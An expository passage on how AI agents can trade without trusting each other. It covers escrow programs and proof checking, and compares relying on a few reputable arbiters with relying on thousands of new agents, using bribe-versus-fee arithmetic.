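Verification and binding commitments can replace reputation when software controls everything at stake. If one agent sells a digital token to another, a public program can hold the token and the money and release them only when it has both. Neither agent needs a track record or a reason to fear punishment, and either can abandon its identity right after the trade without harming the other. Similarly, Duclaux and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust whoever found the proof.

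For most work, no escrow program can make the judgement the buyer needs, such as whether a translation is good, advice is sound or a security review is careful. The buyer then relies on the reputation of other parties, usually looking at past behaviour to decide which arbiter, reviewer or chip manufacturer to believe. The operator's record matters too, because the operator chooses what the agent does outside the attested program.

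Relying on an arbiter's reputation instead of an AI agent's can still be worthwhile, because the arbiter meets the conditions for reputation better. Suppose an arbiter earns a $1 fee on each of 10,000 contracts a year, and would lose its customers if it took a bribe. A $500 bribe would then cost it $10,000 a year. A new agent has no such income to lose, and its operator can quickly replace it. Customers also need to judge only a few arbiters instead of thousands of agents.

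However, relying on a few parties makes their failures more serious. If someone steals a manufacturer's signing key, buyers can no longer trust any attestation that depends on it. An arbiter that decides larger contracts will also attract larger bribes. A $50,000 bribe would equal five years of the arbiter's fees, so its good record would be much weaker protection.
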